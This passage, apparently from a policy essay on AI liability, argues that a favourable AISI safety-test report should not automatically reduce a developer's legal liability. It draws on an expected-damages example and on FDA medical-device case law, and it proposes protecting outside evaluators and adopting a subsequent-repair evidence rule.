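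Some legal protection for tested models would encourage developers to submit to tests. Testing can now increase a developer's legal risk. For example, a victim's lawyer could use AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 to show that OpenAI knew its safeguards were weak, while a company that never invited AISI to test its models would have no such record. Developers might also give evaluators deeper access if a good result had some legal value.

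Legal protection for passing a test can reduce a developer's incentive to take further precautions. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, so the developer expects to pay $10 million. An extra safeguard costs $4 million and halves the chance of harm. The developer should buy it, because it saves $5 million in expected damages. Now suppose a favourable government report halves the damages the developer would owe. The developer will spend $2 million on getting the test, since the report saves it $5 million. But the safeguard now saves only $2.5 million, so the developer doesn't buy it, and the chance of harm stays at 1% instead of falling to 0.5%.

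These figures are invented, and a test may reveal a problem that the developer then fixes. But a developer could still choose the tests it expects to pass, and AISI would face far more pressure if a single report could save a company billions.

American law on medical devices is a useful comparison. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval after a full safety review protected a device's manufacturer from many state lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused similar protection for a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared mainly because it resembled devices already on sale. The FDA spent about 1,200 hours on the average full review and about 20 on the average shorter one.

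AISI's tests are much more like the shorter review than the full one. They cover some risks for a short time, and AISI declines to say that any model is safe. Even using the full FDA review to deny compensation to an injured patient is controversial. A fixed reduction in liability for a favourable AISI report therefore seems unjustified. Courts could still consider the report as evidence that the developer took care over the risk and version that AISI tested, provided the developer also discloses its unfavourable results.

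There are better ways to encourage testing. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside evaluators, who may otherwise fear that a developer will sue them. The Code bars signatories from retaliating against evaluators who test released models responsibly. It also normally bars signatories from delaying publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Lawmakers could also borrow from the American rule of evidence that stops victims from using a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence. Under a similar rule, if a developer strengthened a filter because AISI had broken it, a victim could still cite AISI's finding but couldn't use the repair as proof of negligence.
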